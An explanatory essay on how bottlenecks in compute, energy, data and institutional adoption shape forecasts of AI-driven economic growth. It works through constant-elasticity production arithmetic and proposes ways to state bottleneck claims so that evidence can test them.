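# Bottleneck Arguments in AI Economic Forecasting and How to Test Them

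## What a bottleneck argument says

Economists and AI researchers have forecast that artificial intelligence (AI) will add anywhere from about 0.1 to about 30 percentage points to yearly economic growth over the next decade. US growth has held at roughly 2 per cent a year for 150 years (Jones 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*). An economy doubles in about 35 years at that rate, and in under three at 30 per cent. Much of the gap between the forecasts comes from different beliefs about bottlenecks, that is, whether something scarce (chips, electricity, data, or the speed at which organisations change) will hold the economy back even if AI keeps improving.

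*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects fourteen such forecasts published between March 2023 and September 2025. Twelve put the addition at 2.8 points a year or less, and the other two put it at 18 and 30. The table shows six of the fourteen, from Daron Acemoglu of MIT, the Penn Wharton Budget Model (a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania), the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries), the bank Goldman Sachs, the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, and the research group Epoch AI.

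| Forecast | Yearly figure | What grows | What the forecasters assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | +0.07 points | US total factor productivity | AI affects 4.6% of tasks within ten years |
| Penn Wharton (2025) | +0.15 points | US productivity and GDP | 40–50% of workers use AI after a decade |
| OECD (2024) | +0.25 to 0.6 points | US total factor productivity | Sectors that AI barely improves drag on the rest |
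| Goldman Sachs (2023) | +1.5 points | US output per worker | The ten years start once businesses have widely adopted AI |
| Korinek and Suh (2024) | growth of 18% | GDP | Machines take over all tasks within 20 years |
| Epoch AI (2025) | growth of 30% by 2035 | World output | Investors pour more than a tenth of world output into computing |

The rows measure different things, and a careless comparison can be off by a factor of ten. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts Korinek's estimate at 25 times Acemoglu's, but it compares Korinek's 18 per cent a year with Acemoglu's productivity gain of 0.71 per cent over ten years. The ratio of the yearly figures is above 200. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) converts the midpoint of Acemoglu's separate GDP estimates to about 0.12 per cent a year. Rounded to one decimal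 place, his yearly productivity and GDP figures are both 0.1 per cent.

Acemoglu's arithmetic shows where a bottleneck enters. He starts from an estimate that AI could affect 20 per cent of US tasks, then assumes that firms will find it profitable to automate 23 per cent of those within ten years. Together these give 4.6 per cent of tasks, and cutting the labour cost of each by 27 per cent produces only a small saving across the whole economy. Korinek and Suh do not limit automation in this way.

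It is disputed whether beliefs about bottlenecks explain the gap. Cunningham has argued that forecasters mostly disagree about how fast AI will improve and largely agree on the economics. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* by asking 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 forecasters with proven records and 401 members of the public to predict US growth under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Among the economists, disagreement about growth within a given scenario made up 16 per cent of the variance in forecasts for 2030, disagreement about which scenario would occur made up 0.3 per cent, and nearly all the rest was each person's own uncertainty. Even assuming that AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median economist forecast growth of only 3.5 per cent a year in the late 2040s. The economists' most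 common reason for modest growth was slow and uneven diffusion, and they also named energy, chips and data centre construction.

The two views are easier to reconcile than they look. Survey respondents' forecasts vary far less than those of published models, and the most extreme published forecasts differ mainly in the share of tasks they assume machines will take over, as Cunningham's view implies. But a forecaster's figure for that share often reflects a belief about bottlenecks too, because it depends on what firms can afford and what regulators permit.

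### Binding and slack

A bottleneck, or binding constraint, is the input whose scarcity currently sets the level of output. Adding more of it would raise output, while adding more of the other inputs would raise it only a little. Suppose a bakery's bakers can shape 300 loaves an hour, its oven can bake 200, and its counter staff can sell 240. The bakery sells 200 loaves an hour because the oven is the binding constraint. Hiring another baker would only produce more unbaked dough. The bakers and counter staff have slack, meaning capacity the bakery can't currently use.

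Now the owner buys a second oven. Baking capacity doubles to 400, but sales rise only a fifth, to 240, because the counter has become the bottleneck. Faster tills would lift sales to 300, the most the bakers can make. Relieving one constraint raises sales only until the next one limits them.

Whether ovens are the bottleneck depends on the date and on the quantities of the other inputs. Someone who projects ten years of stagnation from a scarcity of ovens today has to explain why nobody will buy another one. Someone who replies that more ovens are on order has to say what will limit output once they arrive, and how far above today's level that limit is.

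In the bakery, no input can replace another. In most of the economy, inputs can replace one another to some degree, and the more easily they do, the less a shortage of one matters. Inputs that cannot easily replace each other are called *complements*, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses the degree of complementarity to judge whether one input can hold back AI research. Complementarity is hard to measure. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data from four AI laboratories for 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether research labour can replace computing capacity. They found that it can under one version of their model, but that the two are complements under a second version, which allowed for the growing scale of leading models.

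The same logic applies to whole economies, except that idle workers can move to other jobs. *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, describes a hypothetical economy that produces only writing and buildings. AI makes writing a hundred times faster and does nothing for construction. If half the workforce wrote before, almost all of those people can now build, so the economy roughly doubles. That is a large gain, but only a fiftieth of the speed-up in writing. Economists express this with a weak-link formula, in which the scarcest essential task limits total output.

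### Four constraints that forecasters invoke for AI

Compute is the computing capacity available to train and run AI models, in practice specialised chips and their memory. A shortage limits how capable the next models become and how much work existing models can do at once, since every running copy occupies hardware. Laboratories also use much of their compute for experiments, so a shortage can slow research into getting more out of each chip.

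Energy can be a bottleneck because data centres run on electricity, and power stations and grid connections can take longer to build than the data centres that need them. Local opposition may add to the delay. The Tribune's *AI adoption set to accelerate* (2026) reports a World Economic Forum survey in which 79 per cent of chief economists expected significant community pushback against data-centre expansion.

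Data means the text, images and records of human work that models learn from. Without enough of the right kind, models stop improving or never learn certain jobs, so they can take over only a narrow range of tasks. The Gradient reported a warning that high-quality text might run out by 2026, and added that experts have never written down much of what they know.

Institutional adoption is the speed at which firms, professions and regulators change how they work. When this is the bottleneck, the AI performs well but produces no economic gain because nobody has reorganised the job around it or because rules restrict its use. In an example from AI Frontiers, a hospital that wants software to read its scans must first deal with device regulation, malpractice liability and insurers' payment codes.

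Compute, energy and data determine how much AI there is and how good it is, while adoption determines how much of it the economy uses. Claims about these two kinds of bottleneck therefore need different evidence. A new model that beats every earlier one is evidence against the claim that data has run out, but not against the claim that hospitals are slow to adopt AI.

### Limit, delay and cost

People use the word "bottleneck" for claims of very different strength. A limit claim holds that output can never pass a certain level, a delay claim that output will arrive later, and a cost claim that it will cost more. Here is one of each about electricity, with invented numbers:

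- Limit: the United States can never supply data centres with more than 100 gigawatts, so AI output will stop growing once they draw that much.
- Delay: grid connections take three years longer than data centres do to build, so the AI output planned for 2028 will arrive in 2031.
- Cost: operators will install their own gas turbines instead of waiting for the grid, so the output will arrive in 2028 and cost a tenth more.

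If the limit claim is right, output flattens and stays flat, no matter how much time passes or how much buyers offer to pay. If the delay claim is right, output falls short of expectations in 2028 but meets them by 2031. An observer in 2029 who looks only at output cannot tell these two cases apart, so even a real queue for grid connections does not establish a limit. If the cost claim is right, output arrives on schedule, but prices and profit margins suffer. Economists have four signals for judging whether a constraint binds at all, but they are useful only after a forecaster has settled which claim is being made.

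How much a delay matters depends on the forecast's time horizon. Suppose AI adds Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points a year to growth in output per worker. After ten years, output per worker is about 16 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been. If the process starts three years late, it is only about 11 per cent higher. That is a serious error in a ten-year forecast, but the same delay would matter little over fifty years. Jones argues for a delay on a larger scale, in which weak links postpone the big gains until machines have taken over the vast majority of those links. The economist Matt Clancy, whom The Gradient quotes on the automation of invention, goes further and argues that growth does not accelerate at all if some steps cannot be automated.

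### The measures

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year, and GDP growth is its yearly increase after removing inflation. Forecasters expect US growth of 2.6 per cent for 2026, and the large Wall Street firms expect between 1.9 and 2.5 per cent for 2027, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades* (2026). An AI effect of 0.1 percentage points would be lost in the spread of those forecasts, while an effect of 10 points would be obvious.

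Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain. A bakery raises its TFP if it sells more bread with the same staff and ovens because someone found a better way to run the morning. If it sells more because it bought another oven, the gain comes from capital. AI needs many data centres, which count as capital. Several of the forecasters whom Karger and colleagues surveyed expected a good part of the gains from AI to show up as more capital per worker, which would make TFP look weak even in a strong economy. The economists' median forecast was TFP growth of 1.2 per cent a year by 2030, against about 1 per cent in 2025.

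Capital expenditure (capex) is spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres, chips and power equipment. It raises GDP in the year the money is spent, before anyone has become more productive. The International Monetary Fund estimates that AI-related technology investment added 0.5 percentage points to US growth in 2025, according to Gulf News' *IMF says AI could transform economic policy* (2026). That is several times Acemoglu's yearly figure, but it does not refute him, because he estimated AI's effect on productivity once firms use it.

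The adoption rate is the share of firms or workers that use AI at all. A company that drafts one email a month with a chatbot counts the same as one that has rebuilt its billing department around AI, so forecasters also need a measure of intensity, meaning how much people use AI and for what. In the World Economic Forum survey, 97 per cent of chief economists expected adoption to rise over the next year and 69 per cent expected meaningful productivity gains.

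### Who stresses bottlenecks and who doubts them

Many growth economists put bottlenecks at the centre of their forecasts. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to this focus. Those who doubt bottleneck arguments include many people who build or study AI systems, such as Leopold Aschenbrenner, who has suggested that growth could reach 30 per cent a year by the end of this decade, as well as economists such as Korinek.

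The two camps overlap. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, are leading exponents of the weak-link view. In their model, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation, but it explodes around 2060 if the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry. Ege Erdil, lead author of the Epoch AI model that yields 30 per cent growth, has said that this figure is not a personal prediction for the United States over the next ten years, and that such growth will probably take longer.

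## Putting the argument into a formula

Economists turn the idea of a bottleneck into arithmetic with an equation that they call the constant-elasticity production function. With all tasks sorted into two groups, it reads:

Y = [s·A^r + (1 − s)·B^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is total output. A is the amount of work on the tasks that AI improves, and B is the amount of work on all the others. Both start at 1, so Y does too. The share s is the part of today's spending that goes to group A. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily buyers replace one kind of work with the other. If group A's work becomes 10 per cent cheaper relative to group B's, buyers use about 5 per cent more of it relative to B when σ is 0.5, and about 10 per cent more when σ is 1. When σ is 0, they use the two in fixed proportions, like the bakery's ovens and tills. The exponent r is calculated from σ.

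Because s is a share of money, counting tasks can give the wrong value. If AI can do 40 of the 50 tasks in an accounts department, but the other ten take up half the payroll, s is 0.5, not 0.8.

### The ceiling

Now suppose AI makes its tasks free and unlimited while everything else stays as it was. A grows without bound and B stays at 1. When σ is below 1, r is negative, and a huge number raised to a negative power is close to zero, so the first term inside the brackets disappears. That leaves

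Y = (1 − s)^(σ/(σ − 1))

which is a finite number. With s = 0.3 and σ = 0.5 the exponent is −1, and output rises by a factor of 1/0.7, or 1.43. A car journey obeys the same arithmetic. If the motorway takes up 30 per cent of the travelling time and then suddenly takes none, the trip lasts 70 per cent as long and the average speed rises by 1.43.

The table gives the factor by which output rises when s is 0.3.

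| σ | AI tasks improve tenfold | Thousandfold | Without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.16 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| 0.5 | 1.37 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| 0.8 | 1.76 | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| 0.9 | 1.88 | 4.8 | 25 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 7.9 | no ceiling |

At σ = 0.5, a tenfold improvement gives output of 1/(0.7 + 0.03), or 1.37. If two forecasters agree on this σ but disagree about whether AI will become ten times better or infinitely better, their output forecasts differ by about 4 per cent. When σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling, because enough of A can make up for any shortage of B.

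The value of σ will be hard to settle early. In the tenfold column, the factors for σ = 0.8 and σ = 0.9 are 1.76 and 1.88, close enough that ordinary measurement error would hide the difference, yet the ceilings are 4.2 and 25. Improvements on the scale of the middle column are plausible. Taylor (2026), in *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online*, reproduces an abstract by Mert Demirer, Andrey Fradkin and Nadav Tadelis, who found that the price of machine intelligence had fallen roughly a thousandfold.

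The share matters as much as the elasticity. With σ at 0.5, raising s from 0.3 to 0.9 increases the ceiling from 1.43 to 10. A forecast of a low ceiling therefore needs measurements of both.

Jones and Tonetti put real shares into the formula. Software is about 2 per cent of US GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2 per cent at σ = 0.5 and by less than 1 per cent at σ = 0.3. For all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, the gain is 19 per cent at σ = 0.3 (their text gives 18), 50 per cent at σ = 0.5, and more than 200 per cent at σ = 0.75. The software example is a weaker guide to AI because it fixes s at the software industry's current share. If cheap code lets firms hand a billing clerk's work to a program, that work joins group A and s rises.

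### Letting the workers move

The ceiling is calculated with B fixed at 1, which assumes that people whose tasks are automated sit idle. In practice many of them would take up the remaining work. Suppose that people initially did all the tasks, and that everyone whose task is automated moves to a remaining one and works just as well there. Each remaining task then gets 1/(1 − s) times as much labour, and the ceiling becomes (1 − s)^(1/(σ − 1)). For s = 0.3 and σ = 0.5, it rises from 1.43 to 2.04.

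The correction grows quickly with s. Jones and Tonetti consider an economy in which machines do 95 per cent of tasks without limit and people do the last 5 per cent. At σ = 0.3, the formula without movement gives a gain of 3.6 times, while moving everyone into the last 5 per cent gives 72 times. Both figures are upper limits, but a forecaster who quotes the first as the most that AI could do for a nearly automated economy is assuming that most workers sit idle.

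Movement also explains how growth can be steady despite a ceiling. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, workers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, and the part of productivity that comes from labour grows at that fraction divided by (1 − σ). Jones and Tonetti estimate the fraction at 1.7 per cent a year for US private business since 1950. Dividing by 0.7 gives 2.4 per cent, close to the 2.3 per cent they measure. But spreading the same stock of machines over more tasks lowers productivity somewhat. In 2019, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out a model of this kind, in which the pace of automation is set outside the model and neither machines nor people get better at any given task. They concluded that bottlenecks may restrain growth, but that growth could explode if AI took over every task in producing both goods and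 ideas.

### Acemoglu's multiplication

Acemoglu's 2024 estimate is small for a different reason. He assumes that AI could affect 20 per cent of tasks, but that firms cut labour costs by 27 per cent on only 4.6 per cent of all tasks. Labour makes up about 57 per cent of the total cost, so the overall saving on those tasks is about 15.4 per cent. Multiplying the share of tasks by the saving gives 0.046 × 0.154 = 0.0071, a productivity gain of 0.71 per cent over ten years, or about 0.07 per cent a year.

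This calculation leaves out σ, but including it would make little difference. When a small saving applies to a small share of spending, the gain is close to the share times the saving, whatever the elasticity. With Acemoglu's inputs, the constant-elasticity formula gives a gain of 0.71 per cent at σ = 0 and 0.77 per cent at σ = 1. Weak links become important only when the saving is large, and Acemoglu uses a saving of only 15 per cent.

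People who disagree with Acemoglu therefore have to dispute his inputs. Even if every exposed task were worth automating, the same multiplication would give 0.2 × 0.154, or 3.1 per cent over the decade, which is only about 0.3 points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel challenged several of his empirical choices in 2024 and, as Jones and Tonetti report, arrived at 0.7 points a year, about ten times his figure. Acemoglu's inputs also describe the AI of 2024 or earlier. Models have improved a great deal since, so his exposed share and saving per task are both probably too low.

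### Jones and Tonetti's model

Jones and Tonetti use the formula to estimate how much automation mattered in the past, then project the result into the future. In their model, either a machine or a person can do each task, and the two are interchangeable within it. They set σ between tasks to 0.3, a value taken from published estimates of how readily capital replaces labour.

A firm switches a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so the firm saves nothing at the moment of the switch. The savings grow afterwards because machines keep improving, while people barely improve at any one task. Jones and Tonetti use the example of inverting a matrix without a computer, a task at which today's college graduate is probably not much better than one from 1950.

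In the March 2026 version of their paper, Jones and Tonetti find that machines in US private business improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people between 1950 and 2023. This lead affects growth only to the extent that the economy uses machines, so they multiply it by capital's share of income, which averaged 35 per cent. That gives about 1.3 points a year. All other sources together contributed about −0.1, for total TFP growth of 1.2 per cent a year.

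If automation had stopped in 1950, machines would have kept improving, but only on the third of tasks they did then. Those tasks would have become very cheap and, because σ is low, spending on them would have shrunk. Capital's share of income, which was in fact 42 per cent in 2023, would have fallen to almost nothing. The formula multiplies the machines' lead by that share, so the lead would have added almost nothing to growth. Jones and Tonetti calculate that at least 87 per cent of TFP growth would have vanished. Likewise, a technology such as AI adds little in the long run if it gets vastly better at a fixed set of tasks, because growth depends on how fast the set expands.

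The figure is less certain than its two digits suggest. At σ = 0.1 the loss is 57 per cent, and at σ = 0.5 it is 134 per cent, which means productivity would have fallen. The larger weakness is the data on past automation, which Jones and Tonetti got by having ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken over each one, decade by decade. If the true pace of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, the machines' lead in private business drops from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the paper gives no estimate of the loss for that case. In January Jones and Tonetti called this the weak link in their results.

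To project the future, they add a feedback loop. Firms spend part of output on research, research yields ideas, ideas improve machines much more than people, and better machines take over more tasks and raise output again. They run the loop along the two paths from the introduction. In the first, machines keep their historical lead of 3.6 points. In the second, machines everywhere improve as they have in the computer industry, with a lead of 9.5 points. On the first path, income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than if growth had stayed constant. On the second, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040.

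They also vary the share of tasks that machines eventually take. If people keep 3 per cent of tasks for ever, growth eventually falls to 0.5 per cent a year, the rate at which people improve. If machines take every task, growth explodes. On the historical path, the two cases look the same for the next 75 years, so a reader could not tell from this decade's GDP which one is coming.

Whether growth explodes depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ, the strength of the whole loop. It must exceed 1, and they approximate it as

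Φ ≈ (people's improvement + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / output growth

With the historical figures, Φ is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or just under 1. With the computer industry's figures, it is (0.5 + 4/0.7)/3, or about 2. Increasing σ from 0.3 to 0.5 in the historical case, with the other figures unchanged, raises Φ to 1.3 and makes the slow path explosive. That change in σ is well within the range that economists dispute.

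The figures have moved from version to version.

| Version (2026) | TFP growth lost if automation had stopped in 1950 | Extra income in 2060, historical path | Growth in 2040, computer path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, January | essentially all | 19% | not modelled |
| Jones and Tonetti, March | 87% | 13% | nearly 10% |
| Jones's slides, May | not given | 15% | 13% |

Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February, attributes around half of past growth to automation. Jones and Tonetti's March text explains how different estimates can all be defensible. Automation contributes nothing if the term means only the moment of switching, but accounts for most of growth if it includes every later improvement in the machines.

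The elasticity has changed too. The blog Bayesian Investor, which discussed the model in July 2026, gives σ as 0.2. That value helps explain an example in the version of Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* published that summer. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports that, in this example, replacing all cognitive labour, worth half of the economy's inputs, raises GDP by 19 per cent. The ceiling formula gives 19 per cent at σ = 0.2 and 35 per cent at the earlier value of 0.3. The estimated gain from replacing cognitive labour has therefore stayed at about a fifth of GDP, although both the elasticity and cognitive labour's share of inputs have changed.

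### Fast growth below the ceiling

Epoch AI's GATE model uses the same kind of equation but predicts much faster growth. In GATE, investors decide how much of world output to spend on chips and AI research, and the resulting computing power takes over more and more tasks. As in Jones and Tonetti's model, tasks are complements, and the default setting corresponds to a σ of about 0.6. Yet Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth may exceed 20 per cent a year when AI can do only 30 per cent of tasks, and that it passes 30 per cent a year when AI can do 50 to 70 per cent of them.

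Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argued in 2023 that much of the speed comes from the ability to buy more AI workers. A richer economy cannot quickly produce more people, but it can build more chips, and each chip adds AI workers whose output helps pay for more chips. If doubling every input more than doubles output, growth accelerates with each round of investment. Potlogea and Ho add that AI labour could multiply fast enough for explosive growth even if doubling the inputs only doubles output.

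The ceiling formula shows how 20 per cent growth can coexist with complementary tasks. With σ = 0.6 and 30 per cent of tasks automated (s = 0.3), output can rise to at most about 1.7 times its initial level if workers stay put and 2.4 times if they move. An economy growing at 20 per cent a year would reach these ceilings in about three and five years. Growth continues at that rate in GATE only because the automated share keeps rising, which raises the ceiling. Someone who rejects GATE's forecasts should therefore dispute how quickly AI takes over tasks in the model.

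Potlogea and Ho tried to slow growth in the model. They let AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, made investors unsure how far automation would go, and stopped workers from moving between tasks. With all three changes, growth was still 12 per cent when AI could do 40 per cent of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak. But some of GATE's output is plainly wrong. In the default run, the world economy grows 23 per cent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. Wall Street's forecasts for the United States that year are near 2 per cent. The model also finds that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025. Potlogea and Ho cannot say which part of the model causes the mismatch. GATE leaves out the slow spread of technology through firms and the robots that physical work would need, and both omissions bias it towards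 faster growth. It also leaves out TFP growth, which biases it the other way.

### Can the weak links be strengthened?

In Jones and Tonetti's model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task according to a fixed pattern. Coey objects that this ignores incentives. When one task holds back the rest, whoever solves it earns a fortune, so research should flow there. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) gives him some theoretical support with a model in which machines improve at a task as data about it accumulate. If tasks are complements, the low σ makes the ceiling low but also makes it profitable to raise, so firms put more of their capital into the tasks that are short of data, and automation keeps spreading. If tasks are good substitutes, capital may instead go to the tasks where machines are already productive, and automation can stall on a small set.

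Businesses already had this incentive to automate their most expensive tasks in 1950, but Jones and Tonetti estimate that the yearly rate of automation has stayed around 2 per cent since then and slowed a little after 2000. Their historical path therefore already includes whatever effect the incentive has had. Directed research can raise the rate only if AI makes bottleneck tasks easier to automate than they used to be.

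Coey also proposes adding digital workers to the model as a third way of doing each task, alongside machines and people, with a stock that grows through investment. This changes the algebra little, because machines and people are already interchangeable within every task and machines already accumulate through investment, so a digital worker is one more kind of machine. It speeds up growth if it can do the tasks that only people do now. The argument then becomes a factual question about which tasks those are.

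Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building and calming a patient with dementia at night. The blog Bayesian Investor expects AI and robots to beat people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires, and expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040. Its reason is that about a decade ago AI changed from systems built for a single job to systems whose learning carries over between jobs, while Jones and Tonetti's data stop between 2017 and 2023. The blog argues that the elasticity between human and machine tasks stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links, but it still expects energy to limit growth after 2030. In the formula, power stations would then replace electricians in group B, and a forecaster would need new values of s and σ.

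Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, reaches the opposite conclusion. The economist Pascual Restrepo had modelled a world in which enough computing power can do any human task, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. Bara separates cognitive from physical tasks and assumes that replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computation as replacing an hour of cognitive work. In his example, machines take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92. The second date follows almost entirely from this assumed gap and his assumption that computing power grows 22 per cent a year, since each factor of ten in the gap adds 11.5 years. If computing power doubled every year, physical work would follow cognitive work after about 23 years. Bara's dates are therefore only as reliable as his estimate of the computation needed to run a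 robot, and he describes his parameters as rough. If some physical tasks can never be automated, however, labour keeps a share of income indefinitely.

Coey also objects that AI can make people better at tasks it doesn't take over. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a better computer improves only the tasks that computers do, but people often use AI as an assistant on tasks that only people do. Once A is unlimited, output is proportional to B, so a tool that makes people 20% faster at the remaining work raises the ceiling by 20%. With σ = 0.5, raising s from 0.3 to about 0.42 would raise the ceiling by the same amount.

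### Research with its own weak links

The same equation applies to research. Y is now the rate at which laboratories find better algorithms, and the inputs are research labour, computing power and data. If AI supplies unlimited research labour while compute and data stay fixed, the ceiling is again (1 − s)^(σ/(σ − 1)), where s is now the share of research spending that goes to labour. If s is one half, a value chosen only for illustration, research speeds up by a factor of 1.2 at σ = 0.2, 2 at σ = 0.5 and 16 at σ = 0.8. Benjamin Jones applied this kind of cost-share reasoning to research in 2025. Whitfill and Wu's estimates of σ fall on both sides of 1 depending on the version of their model, so it is unclear whether there is a ceiling at all.

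Faster research matters more than faster accounting because its results feed into later research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes this feedback with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. Better algorithms affect the discovery of further algorithms in two ways. The direct effect usually slows discovery, because the easy improvements are found first. The indirect effect comes from better algorithms making more capable AI models, which then do more of the research. Its strength is found by multiplying the elasticities of each step. If the two effects add up to more than 1, progress accelerates even with the number of researchers and the amount of compute held fixed.

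Some invented numbers show how small a difference can decide whether progress slows or accelerates. Suppose 1 per cent better algorithms speed up discovery by 0.4 per cent directly and make models 0.5 per cent more capable. If each 1 per cent of capability speeds up discovery by 0.8 per cent, the total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, and progress gradually slows. If each 1 per cent of capability speeds up discovery by 1.4 per cent, the total is 1.1, and progress accelerates.

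A bottleneck lowers that last elasticity. In the constant-elasticity formula, the response of output to an input equals the input's current share of spending. If s is one half, 1 per cent more AI research labour at first speeds up research by 0.5 per cent. With σ = 0.5, once that labour has grown tenfold, another 1 per cent adds only 0.09 per cent. A loop can therefore pass the threshold for a while and then drop below it because the compute for experiments has not kept up. Expanding the other inputs relieves the bottleneck, and a more productive economy can pay for more chips and data. But this depends on building factories and power stations, which takes longer than improving software.

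In the authors' own calibration, the threshold is a 15 per cent gain in research productivity for each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many AI tests. From reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, they estimate the actual gain at about 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents, and they believe it has been rising. This estimate is rough, so the distance to the threshold is uncertain. They ask AI companies to publish how much of their research spending goes to people, data, experiments and running models as researchers. Those four shares would replace the invented one half in the example above, and tracking how they change as AI labour gets cheaper would give an estimate of σ.

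## Stating the claim so that evidence can count against it

Someone who says that "power will hold back AI" has given no quantity and no date, and almost nothing that happens over the next ten years could prove them wrong. If data centres multiply, the speaker can reply that they would have multiplied faster with more power. If they don't, power gets the blame, even if buyers simply lost interest. The claim becomes testable once its author has made six decisions, in this order:

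1. Name the scarce input, and the output that it holds back.
2. Say whether the claim is of a limit, a delay or a cost.
3. Give a quantity and a date.
4. Name the indicator and its publisher.
5. Say what the indicator would show if the input were slack.
6. Write all this down before looking at the data.

The word "power" covers several inputs. Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, argues that America has enough electricity for its data centres but has trouble getting it to them. If so, the claim should be about grid connections or transmission lines, and counting power stations won't test it. The Week's *Data centers* reports that regulators in New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline meant to serve an Oracle project, so the missing input there was a permit. The claim should also specify which output the shortage limits, because a shortage that slows data-centre construction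 may barely affect GDP.

A bottleneck claim needs units for its quantities. The "10x" in TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* compares growth rates, using figures from the insurance broker Howden. Since 2000, data centres' demand for power has grown by 19 per cent a year and the grid by 2 per cent. Data centres accounted for about 5 per cent of the grid in 2025. If both rates continued, their share would reach about 11 per cent in 2030. A forecaster has to determine whether the grid can supply that much.

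Public indicators exist for several of the inputs that people call bottlenecks. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, lists some of these indicators and their weaknesses.

| Indicator | Publisher | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Export prices of Korean memory chips | Bank of Korea | Cover only one of the inputs to computing |
| Capital expenditure of large technology firms | The firms, in quarterly filings | Includes spending unrelated to AI and leaves out leased data centres |
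| Data-centre construction | US Census Bureau | Covers the buildings, which are worth less than the equipment inside |
| Investment in computers | US Bureau of Economic Analysis | Includes ordinary office computers |
| Share of firms that use AI | US Census Bureau, every two weeks | Does not measure how much they use it |

Soto and colleagues note that if capital expenditure keeps rising while construction levels off, supply may have hit a constraint, or firms may be shifting their spending towards software. Because the same data fit both explanations, a forecaster has to say in advance which resources a bottleneck would leave idle. A shortage of grid connections would leave chips in warehouses and finished buildings waiting for electricity, while a shortage of chips would leave buildings with electricity half empty.

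Forecasters should write the claim down before they see the data, because the result can depend on how they analyze the data. One way to estimate how much computer investment is due to AI is to extend the pre-2023 trend and attribute everything above it to AI. A forecaster who picks the trend after seeing the data can make this estimate larger or smaller at will. Statistical agencies also revise their figures, so the forecaster should specify which release will be used to test the claim.

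### Three versions of one claim

Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* reports that the International Energy Agency (IEA) counts 120 gigawatts of data-centre capacity worldwide and expects another 120 by the end of the decade. With a baseline of 240 gigawatts at the end of 2030, "power will hold back AI" can be restated as any of the following claims. The other thresholds are invented, and a forecaster would replace them.

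- Delay: at the end of 2030 the world has less than 180 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, mainly because finished sites are waiting for grid connections, and it reaches 240 gigawatts by the end of 2034.
- Cost: at least 30 per cent of the capacity that opens in the United States in 2028 runs mainly on its own generators, and that electricity costs at least a quarter more than grid electricity in the same state.
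- Limit: world capacity at the end of 2033 is at most 5 per cent higher than at the end of 2030, although operators are offering more for electricity than they did in 2030.

The delay claim fails if 200 gigawatts are running in 2030. It also fails if only 160 are running but the finished sites have their connections and lack customers. Without the condition that finished sites are waiting for connections, any shortfall would count as evidence of a power bottleneck. The Week reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that only half of planned capacity may be built in the near term, which would fit the 180-gigawatt threshold. But The Week lists a shortage of workers, slow permits and local opposition among the causes, alongside the grid and a lack of gas turbines. The delay claim also fails if capacity is still near 180 gigawatts in 2034, which would favor the limit claim.

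The cost claim fails if few operators install generators, or if many do and their electricity costs no more than the grid's. The limit claim fails if capacity grows by 10 per cent between 2030 and 2033. It also fails if capacity stays flat while operators stop bidding for electricity, because the lack of growth would then be due to a lack of demand rather than a shortage of power.

The limit claim is a sharper version of a forecast that the research firm Gartner published in June 2026. Amir (2026) reports it under the headline *Report claims power demands may halt AI data center advances soon*, and TechRadar's later summary uses "could halt". The forecast has a date, 2030, but no outcome that year can contradict "may" or "could". Gartner would need to add a probability, such as 20 per cent, before anyone could score the forecast.

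### Four signals that a constraint binds

A shortfall is not enough to identify a bottleneck, because a country or an industry can lack many things at once. Development economists faced this problem when advising governments of poor countries. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) proposed that a government should first address the constraint whose relaxation would do the most good. Their model measures how tightly each constraint binds by its multiplier, which is the gain from relaxing it slightly, ignoring knock-on effects elsewhere.

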